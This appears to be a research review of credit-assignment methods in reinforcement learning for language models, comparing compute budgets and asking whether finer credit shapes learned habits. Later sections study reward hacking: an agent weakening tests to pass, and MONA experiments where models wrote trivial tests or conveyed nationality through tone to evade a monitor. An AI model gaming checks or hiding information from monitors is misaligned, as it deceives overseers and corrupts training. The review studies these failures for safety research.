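Training runs a gradient calculation on every extra response but not on a continuation used only to estimate a prefix's value, which saves a modest amount of time. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, timed a GRPO run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and responses of at most 1,024 tokens. Generation took 72.9% of the time, and updating the model and recomputing token probabilities took another 18.2%. At those rates, generating 45,000 tokens of continuations takes about as long as generating and training on 36 responses.

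Trees save more because training uses the continuations too. *R²-Searcher* (2026) calculates that a new branch from a random point takes about half as much compute as a full response, so a tree yields about 1.5 times as many finished responses with the same compute. For example, one full response and two branches take as much compute as two full responses but yield three finished responses. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses such trees to train agents, warns that they narrow exploration because more responses share the same opening.

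Whether that matters seems to depend on the starting model. *TreeAdv* (2026) divided 16 finished responses per question among one, two or four trees. One tree worked best for a model that already followed instructions. For a base model, training with one tree stopped improving early, and four trees reached the highest accuracy but also used the most tokens.

The rarity of some decisions is a weaker objection to the budget than it seems, because it doesn't change the ratio between the two methods over a whole run. If the model makes some choice in one response out of a thousand, the 45 extra responses will probably not contain it, whereas continuations can value it at once. But over the run, 46 times as many responses contain, on average, 46 times as many occurrences of that choice. The advantage of continuations is that a developer can aim them at a particular decision, which isn't possible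 with fresh responses.

Long agent tasks require more resources per response, since an attempt may take dozens of turns and use a sandbox, search tools or paid services. In experiments by Wei and colleagues with agents working at a computer terminal, generation took about 80% of GRPO's processor time, not counting the sandboxes. Learning more from each attempt is therefore worthwhile, but this doesn't automatically favor continuations, because each one also requires restoring the environment and running the task to its end. Zhang notes that resetting a sandbox can take from seconds to minutes, a delay that a critic avoids.

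### Few papers match the budgets

Zhang audited how 42 papers on credit assignment report their experiments. Only 19 compared their method with a baseline that had the same model, data and budget. Another 21 partly matched these, and the criterion didn't apply to the other two. Exactly half of the papers quantified the overhead of assigning credit.

Even fewer papers repeated their training runs, only 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents. Half of the 42 papers reported no measure of uncertainty. Many of the gains in this field are 1 to 3 points, so a single run often can't show whether a gain came from a better credit rule or from luck. Zhang's papers are not a random sample, so the proportions may differ in the wider literature.

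Zhang also asks whether a fixed budget should go to more responses or to finer credit, and concludes that no paper answers this systematically. He conjectures that more responses may be better for short reasoning problems and finer credit for long agent tasks.

### Small batches favor a critic

The largest direct comparison appeared after Zhang's audit. Wei and colleagues compared PPO's critic with GRPO at the same number of responses per update, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same training objective but estimated advantages differently. Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter one on terminal tasks of up to 64 turns.

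In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per update, while GRPO led or tied with 1,024 or more. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 responses, and the methods tied at 2,048. DeepSeek-R1 used 512 responses per step, which would fall in the range where the better method depended on the task, though R1 is a far larger model than those tested.

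Comparing compute instead of batch size shows the same pattern. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, and needed an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO and used 18% to 29% less compute. The critic therefore saved compute only when the budget was small.

PPO's results also depended on how much it relied on its critic. In mathematics, the version that relied on it most was among the most efficient choices at small batches, but fell behind GRPO at batches of 1,024 responses or more. This fits the earlier argument that a larger batch removes noise but not bias. Versions that gave more weight to the actual reward never fell significantly behind GRPO at the largest batches in either language task.

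Some of the critic's benefit may come from supplying a better baseline rather than from valuing individual steps. In the simulated control tasks, Wei and colleagues also ran PPO with $\lambda = 1$, where the critic supplies only a baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, this version scored within 0.004 of the one that relied lightly on the critic, so a better baseline accounted for nearly everything the light version achieved. They don't report the same test for language models.

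The control tasks support Zhang's conjecture about length. In Pendulum, GRPO needed 4 responses per update to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic when the task lasted 5 actions, 256 when it lasted 25, and 65,536 when it lasted 200. GRPO also needed larger batches to catch up on the terminal tasks than on mathematics, but those two settings differ in much more than length.

Two features of the language experiments favored PPO. Its critic had access to the reference solution in mathematics, and to the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks, while GRPO has no critic to use this information. The number of updates was also fixed, so GRPO with 128 responses per update was not run for four times as many updates, which would have taken about as much compute as the run with 512 and might have done better.

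That omission matters because the results of uniform credit depend on how its computing budget is divided. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) treats the total number of responses as the product of questions per update, responses per question and the number of updates. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses with 7-billion-parameter models. Models trained with larger groups learned more from the same number of questions, but each question required more computation, so small groups were better at low computing budgets and large groups at high ones. A finer method can therefore appear better than GRPO just because its developers ran GRPO with the wrong group size for the budget.

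### Continuations help if they are well aimed

Jung and colleagues compared PROVER, which uses continuations to value a segment picked by a judge, with ordinary GRPO given as many extra attempts as PROVER had used continuations. Most papers leave out this control. They also adapted the chain and tree versions of Segment Policy Optimization to the same tasks. The table gives average success rates on the household, shopping and search tasks for models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and the compute used per update for the larger model on the household task.

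| Method | Success, 2B | Success, 4B | Tokens per update | Minutes per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% | 237,000 | 3.4 |
| GRPO with extra attempts | 53.6% | 59.8% | not reported | not reported |
| SPO, tree version | 42.4% | 60.4% | 153,000 | 7.2 |
| SPO, chain version | 50.5% | 60.6% | 421,000 | 6.7 |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% | 243,000 | 3.7 |

The extra attempts produced no gain on average. But they only enlarged groups from eight to at most 12, which shrinks the standard error by at most 18%, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from a much larger batch.

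Finer credit alone gained little or nothing. The chain version of SPO generated 78% more text than GRPO on the household task, but on average it did worse with the smaller model and about the same with the larger one. The tree version saved a third of the tokens but took twice as long, because the software had to finish each level before starting the next. So a comparison at equal tokens can favor a method that does worse at equal time. Both were simplified to reduce compute, and the original designs might do better.

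The improvement came from the judge's choice of segment. When Jung and colleagues picked the segment at random instead, but still estimated its value from continuations, the larger model averaged 59.7%, slightly below plain GRPO. In the search task, only 19.5% of the random segments received a positive estimate, compared with 62.5% of those that the usual judge, GPT-5.4 mini, picked.

Because the judge is another source of information, PROVER is a less clear win for finer credit. The judge's fees were 4 to 11 cents per update. A 9-billion-parameter judge that ran locally also worked, with an average of 62.8%, but it was still more than twice the size of the model being trained. On the search task, PROVER's updates took 62% longer than GRPO's, and no control gave GRPO the same amount of time. Jung and colleagues repeated the tests three times but report no repeated training.

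### Finer credit without extra responses

Methods that only reweight existing tokens are easier to justify because they add little computation. DATC, for example, added 6% to 9% to computing time. Using that extra time to sample more responses would reduce the standard error of uniform credit by about 3% to 4%, so even a small real improvement from reweighting would be worthwhile. The greater risk with these methods is that the weights are biased.

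*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) reports one of the few comparisons at a matched budget to repeat its training runs. Over five runs each, CompPO, an architecture-aware method of assigning credit, reached a best accuracy of 61.7%, compared with 56.2% for GRPO. Every CompPO run beat every GRPO run. But each GRPO update used only 16 responses, four for each of four questions. Wei and colleagues found critics most useful at about that batch size, so the advantage might shrink with larger batches.

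Smaller units of credit can also hurt performance, even when they require no extra responses. *ProCredit* (2026) measured an agent's progress and assigned the same signal either to whole turns or to the tokens within them. Crediting turns raised task completion by 8.3 points over crediting tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 3.6 points with a 9-billion-parameter one, and the two tied at 35 billion. In the smallest model, crediting tokens was worse than GRPO. The token version spread each turn's progress evenly over its tokens, so it had no information about which of them mattered. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) suggests, without measuring it, that the instability of finer credit may outweigh its benefits over long training.

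### One response per question against eight

Chen and colleagues went further and used finer credit to cut the number of responses. Their method, HP-RLVR, generates one response per question, while their GRPO runs generated eight. After each response, the model recomputes its probabilities for every token, given the rest of the response and the grader's verdict. Each token gets a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how much those probabilities changed. HP-RLVR multiplies this weight by the response's reward minus the average reward of all earlier responses.

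For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, both methods trained for 100 steps on four questions per step:

| Task | GRPO | HP-RLVR | Speed of HP-RLVR relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63.1% | 65.7% | 1.21 times |
| Programming | 40.7% | 38.9% | 1.46 times |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.30 times |

HP-RLVR also led in mathematics with the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, while GRPO led on the other two tasks at both sizes. Using one-eighth as many responses saved far less than seven-eighths of the time, partly because of the extra scoring. With the smallest model, HP-RLVR took 140 minutes in mathematics, compared with 93 for GRPO.

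These runs used the same number of questions and steps but not the same training time. On the household tasks, HP-RLVR could have trained for more than twice as many steps in the time GRPO took, and might have caught up. The scores are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues trained each model once and reported its best result from four checkpoints. The mathematics tests contained only 90 problems and allowed up to 38,912 tokens per answer, although training had cut answers off at 1,024.

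HP-RLVR differs from GRPO in both its credit and its baseline. In one mathematics run, GRPO learned nothing from 47.7% of the recorded groups because all the responses in each group got the same reward. Using a running average of past rewards as the baseline avoids that waste even with uniform credit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that testing the token weights would require a run with every weight set to 1. Without that run, the comparison is evidence that one response per question can be enough on some tasks, but not that finer credit is the reason.

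### Questions the model never answers correctly

If a model never solves a problem, neither extra responses nor continuations produce any reward to learn from. If it rarely solves the problem, continuations may do better because they are shorter, so more of them fit in the same budget. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the 90 continuations in the earlier budget have an 8.6% chance of including a success, compared with 4.4% for 45 full responses. This assumes that continuing a failed answer is as likely to succeed as starting again, which is often false because the opening may already contain the mistake that made the answer fail.

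The path-finding experiments by Prakash and Buvanesh suggest a third use of the compute budget: changing the questions. VinePPO failed on the task that their model had never solved, and so did a method that rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right. Dr. GRPO, which uses uniform credit, succeeded once they made half of the training questions easier. The easier questions produced the occasional successes that all the methods needed, without requiring more compute per response.

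When the easier half was too easy, the average training reward leveled off near 0.5, because the model solved that half and still failed the other. This puzzle's difficulty is easy to adjust, but for an olympiad problem, a developer would first have to find or write easier problems that require the same skill.

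## Whether finer credit changes the dispositions a model learns

The comparisons so far mostly measure accuracy, but two equally accurate models can behave differently. A *disposition* is a tendency that appears across many situations, including some that training never covered. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins fit this definition because they spread to responses where the reward for the Nerdy personality didn't apply.

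### What an update strengthens

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a reason to expect credit to shape dispositions. Turner argues that reward changes the network, or in his words, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that the trained system won't necessarily pursue reward as a goal. If developers reward a system for putting trash in a bin, the updates strengthen the computations that recognize trash and pick it up, so the system may also tidy up in places where nobody rewards it.

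On this view, uniform credit looks risky because credit determines which computations grow stronger. But in November 2022 Turner withdrew the original claim that reward reinforces the computations that precede it, because it isn't true of policy gradient methods in general. In the earlier example, the opening word "Okay" precedes every reward, but its average credit is zero.

Token-level credit also can't distinguish between computations that produce the same token. Turner imagines a training environment in which the goal is the only red object. Any reward for reaching the goal reinforces "go to the goal" and "go to red things" equally. Both computations lead to the same actions, so even exact credit for every action couldn't separate them. To do that, the developer would have to add situations in which the goal isn't red.

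### Why exact credit could train the same model

Uniform credit and exact advantages have the same expected gradient if the samples are fresh and nothing else changes the update. With a learning rate $\eta$, each training step is then

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\,\big(\nabla J(\theta_k) + \xi_k\big),$$

where $\xi_k$ is sampling noise that averages zero. The two credit rules differ only in $\xi_k$. If the developer makes the steps smaller and takes proportionally more of them, the noise increasingly cancels, and both runs follow the same path through parameter space.

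In that limit the two runs end with the same parameters, so the models behave identically, even in situations that training never covered. If uniform credit instills different dispositions, the cause must be something that this limit leaves out.

### Noise, optimizers and clipping

Real training takes finite steps with limited samples, so uniform credit can make word probabilities drift at random. In the example of the two opening words, suppose each choice has its own raw scores, the learning rate is 0.1, and each update uses one response. After about 94 updates, the expected gradient has raised the probability of method A from 50% to 88%. Over the same period, random drift under uniform credit typically moves "Okay" from 50% to about 62% or 38%, while exact credit doesn't move it. With 100 responses per update, the drift under uniform credit typically moves "Okay" only to about 51% or 49%.

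This drift could affect a disposition if the model is choosing between two methods that work equally well in training but differently elsewhere. With uniform credit, one run might end up favoring the method that generalizes and another the method that doesn't. Exact credit would keep the probability of each method near its starting value.

Adaptive optimizers can turn a difference in gradient noise into a difference in update direction. Adam, for example, divides each parameter's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. Noise cancels in the first average but not in the second. Suppose credit is uniform and each update averages 16 responses. For method A's raw score, the average gradient is 0.15 and the divisor is 0.158, so Adam moves the score at 95% of its full rate. For a choice with a tenth of the effect, the figures are 0.015 and 0.064, which gives 23%. Exact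 credit has no noise in this example, so both scores move at the full rate.

With exact credit, a model would therefore learn weakly useful choices faster relative to strongly useful ones. In a real network each parameter affects many choices, so the size of this effect is hard to predict.

The effect of clipping on reused samples also depends on credit. In the earlier example, clipping pulled "Okay" back after it had drifted to 65%, because uniform credit was nonzero for that token in every response. If its credit is exactly zero, nothing pulls it back, because its position contributes no update for clipping to change.

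In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed how much a trained model can differ from what one would predict from its gradients. They added step credit from continuations to GRPO's ordinary credit in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a small weight on the step credit, accuracy stayed within 3 points of plain GRPO. With a large weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% and average token entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58.

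The step credit still gave an accurate update direction. Singh and colleagues isolated the part of the update that no reweighting of whole responses could produce, and compared it with an independent estimate of the true gradient. The cosine similarity between the two stayed above 0.96 at every checkpoint, but training produced a much more erratic model.

### Token weights that change a habit

Many finer methods don't estimate exact advantages, so they can change the expected gradient too. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) favors close calls, where the model's top two choices for the next token have similar probabilities. A close call can get up to four times the credit of a confident choice when the response's advantage is positive, and as little as a quarter of the penalty when it is negative. The weights average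 1 within each response, but they depend on the outcome and on later tokens, so the proof for uniform credit doesn't cover them.

The models trained this way wrote much longer answers:

| Model | Training runs per method | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, weighted | Tokens per answer, GRPO | Tokens per answer, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 5 | 29.4% | 36.0% | 1,208 | 3,275 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 23.0% | 27.8% | 1,621 | 3,697 |

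Accuracy rose in all eight pairs of runs, possibly because the reasoning was longer. Two of the GRPO runs gave unusually short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens. The two methods also used different training code, and Liu and colleagues didn't run the new code with the weighting turned off. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that a credit rule can change a broad habit even when the reward, questions and starting model stay the same. They aren't evidence about more accurate credit, because nobody checked whether close calls deserved the extra weight.

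### SCAPO and irrelevant details in the prompt

Step scores can also add information that the outcome reward lacks. Human labels can penalize a wrong step even when the final answer is correct, as in Uesato and colleagues' work. A flawed scorer can reward empty text, as PURE's did. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses information about which details of a question don't matter.

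The method, SCAPO, starts with four altered versions of each training question, written by GPT-5.5. One rephrases the question, one adds a typo, one adds scene-setting, and one appends meaningless text. The correct answer stays the same in all four. SCAPO then holds a sampled response fixed and measures how much each token's probability changes when an altered question replaces the original.

Words such as "however" and "wait" changed 2.7 times as much as the average token, and numbers only 0.37 times as much. SCAPO converts these changes into a stability score $u_{i,t}$, which is negative for tokens that are less stable than average, and sets the credit to

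$$\tilde A_{i,t} = A_i + 0.01 \times \min(u_{i,t},\, 0).$$

The correction reduces credit for unstable tokens but doesn't increase it for stable ones, since a stable token can still be wrong. It applies only during the first fifth of training and lowers a group's average credit by at most 0.005. For comparison, GRPO scales its advantages to a standard deviation of 1.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the models also did better on AIME problems with added distractions, on otherwise altered AIME problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

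| Model and method | AIME | AIME with distractions | Altered AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 22.1% | 20.6% | 22.6% | 36.3% |
| 4B, SCAPO | 27.7% | 23.6% | 26.1% | 42.5% |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 7.7% | 6.1% | 7.6% | 27.4% |
| 1.7B, SCAPO | 11.9% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 31.3% |

SCAPO scored higher on every test, but the models didn't become less sensitive to distractions. With the larger model, SCAPO lost 15% of its correct answers when distractions were added, and GRPO lost 7%. With the smaller model, they lost 29% and 21%. SCAPO's larger losses may be due to chance, since there were only 90 original problems, but the results don't support the idea that SCAPO taught the models to ignore irrelevant details. The improvement looks more like a general gain in mathematical ability.

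The gain in science isn't specific to finer credit either. GSPO and SAPO, which keep uniform credit but change how clipping works, reached 41.9% and 41.2% on GPQA with the larger model.

The choice of tokens did matter for accuracy. When Pan and colleagues shuffled the corrections within each response, the smaller model scored 8.3% on AIME, compared with 11.9% for SCAPO. The effect is surprisingly large for such small corrections, and repeated training runs would make the result more convincing.

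### Exact credit makes cheating easier to learn

If a grader has a loophole, exploiting it has a positive true advantage. Suppose a coding agent passes its tests 50% of the time with honest work and 60% of the time if it first weakens one of the tests, which it does in 2% of attempts. The overall pass rate is 50.2%, so weakening a test has an advantage of +0.098. Under uniform credit, it takes about 5,000 attempts, including about 100 in which the agent weakens a test, before the average credit for that action is twice its standard error. Exact credit gives the action +0.098 the first time it occurs and gives nothing to harmless comments the agent wrote in the same attempt.

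More precise credit therefore makes the loophole easier to learn, although uniform credit also reinforces the same action on average. A sudden jump in estimated value could help a developer find the cheating step, but someone would still have to recognize it as cheating and correct the reward.

Random grading errors do much less harm than systematic ones. If a grader flips a fraction $\epsilon$ of its 0-or-1 rewards at random, a correct reward of $R$ becomes $\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)R$ on average. Flipping 10% of the grades therefore shrinks the expected gradient by a fifth without changing its direction. In experiments with a model of about 1 billion parameters, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found no measurable loss from such flips. When the grader checked only the format, the model used the right format 97% of the time, but two training runs achieved only 30% and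 16% of the accuracy gain available with a correct grader. Finer credit would have reduced the noise but still favored the format.

### MONA limits how far reward travels back

A developer can instead assign credit in a way that removes the incentive for some kinds of cheating. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does this by training each step only on its immediate reward, not on later rewards. The immediate reward can include an overseer's judgment of whether the step seems useful for later steps.

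In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid tests and another for passing them. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9 for validity, but the code scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the sum of both rewards, which is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favors trivial tests. MONA credits that step with only the validity reward, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it favors neither.

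The real experiment produced this pattern across ten runs per method. Models trained in the ordinary way wrote correct but overly simple tests and earned more training reward. MONA's models earned less of it, but their code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what the model learned.

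In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. Nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

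Across five runs per method, switching the nationality in otherwise identical applications substantially changed the ordinary model's decisions but had no effect on MONA's. The ordinary model's tendency to avoid mentioning nationality explicitly seems to have come partly from its earlier training, because it persisted even when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded explicit mentions.

These results are the clearest evidence that a change in credit can prevent a model from learning to cheat. Both methods used the same feedback, but MONA leaves out part of the reward by design. This changes what training optimizes, rather than estimating the same advantages more accurately. Exact credit for the full reward would have reinforced the simple tests and the coded tone.

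Another version of the loan experiment shows a risk in methods such as VinePPO. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of a frozen model finishing the task. The model being trained learned to cheat again, by writing summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model. Estimating values from continuations carries a flawed final reward back to earlier steps, even if each step is then trained separately.

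MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that prints the expected answers, and it doesn't remove a tendency to cheat that the model already has. It may also prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The experiments tested the models on the kinds of tasks they were trained on, so the results don't establish how either method affects cheating on other tasks.

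### The closest direct comparison

There appears to be no published experiment that trains the same model with uniform credit and with more accurate credit to compare incidental habits, cheating and behavior on unfamiliar tasks. Singh and colleagues come closest, but their main purpose was to compare accuracy. Credit from continuations, with four continuations at each of five cuts, finished 14.3 points behind uniform credit at equal tokens and 7.8 points behind at equal training time.

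Some models gradually stopped putting their final answer in a box. This made little difference to the reward, because the usual grader accepted the last number in the response if there was no box. In one comparison, it happened in two of the 24 runs that credited each segment with the change in a critic's prediction, and in none of the 24 runs with uniform credit.

Two runs are too few to show that finer credit caused models to stop boxing their answers. If exactly two of 48 runs stopped by chance, both would be in the same group of 24 about half the time. In another study with the same model but a wider range of questions, two uniform-credit runs also stopped boxing their answers. A stricter grader that accepted only boxed answers eliminated the problem in follow-up studies without lowering accuracy. Changing the reward had a much clearer effect here than changing the credit.

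### An experiment that could settle the question

The fair test described earlier would be more informative if researchers trained a neutral habit into the model before reinforcement learning. They could fine-tune a small model to begin half of its answers with a phrase, chosen at random, and use continuations to confirm that the phrase doesn't affect the success rate. Using several such phrases would give more data from each run.

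They would then train copies of this model in at least three ways: with uniform credit, with nearly exact credit estimated from many continuations, and with uniform credit but far more responses per update. The third group matters because extra responses reduce noise without changing the credit rule. The main comparison should leave out length weights, sample reuse and clipping. A further group could add them back to test ordinary GRPO.

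The spread between runs is more informative than the average, because noise would make the phrase more common in some runs and rarer in others, and its average frequency might not change.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The phrase's frequency varies widely with uniform credit, but not with exact credit or more responses | Sampling noise |
| The frequency moves in the same direction in nearly every finer-credit run | Bias in the finer credit |
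| Exact credit and more responses give different results with Adam, but not with plain gradient steps | The optimizer |
| All groups behave alike | The credit rule has little effect on this habit |

With 20 runs per group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the spread in a single phrase's frequency. The runs should differ in their random sampling as well as their training questions. Liu and colleagues varied only the questions, so their runs can't show how much of the difference comes from other randomness in training.

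A second part of the experiment would add a loophole, such as a grader that accepts any response containing the correct answer, which rewards listing several guesses. If the precision argument is right, exact credit should make the model exploit the loophole after fewer updates. Researchers could then test the models on tasks with different loopholes, on tasks where the instructions forbid guessing, and on ordinary questions with no grader. If a model also exploits the new loopholes, it has acquired a broader disposition to cheat rather than a trick specific to the original grader.

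The researchers should compare models at the same training reward and the same rate of cheating, as well as after the same number of updates. Otherwise a method that learns faster could seem to produce a different disposition when it has only progressed further. If models that cheat equally often in training also cheat equally often on the new tasks, finer credit probably changed only how fast they learned to cheat.
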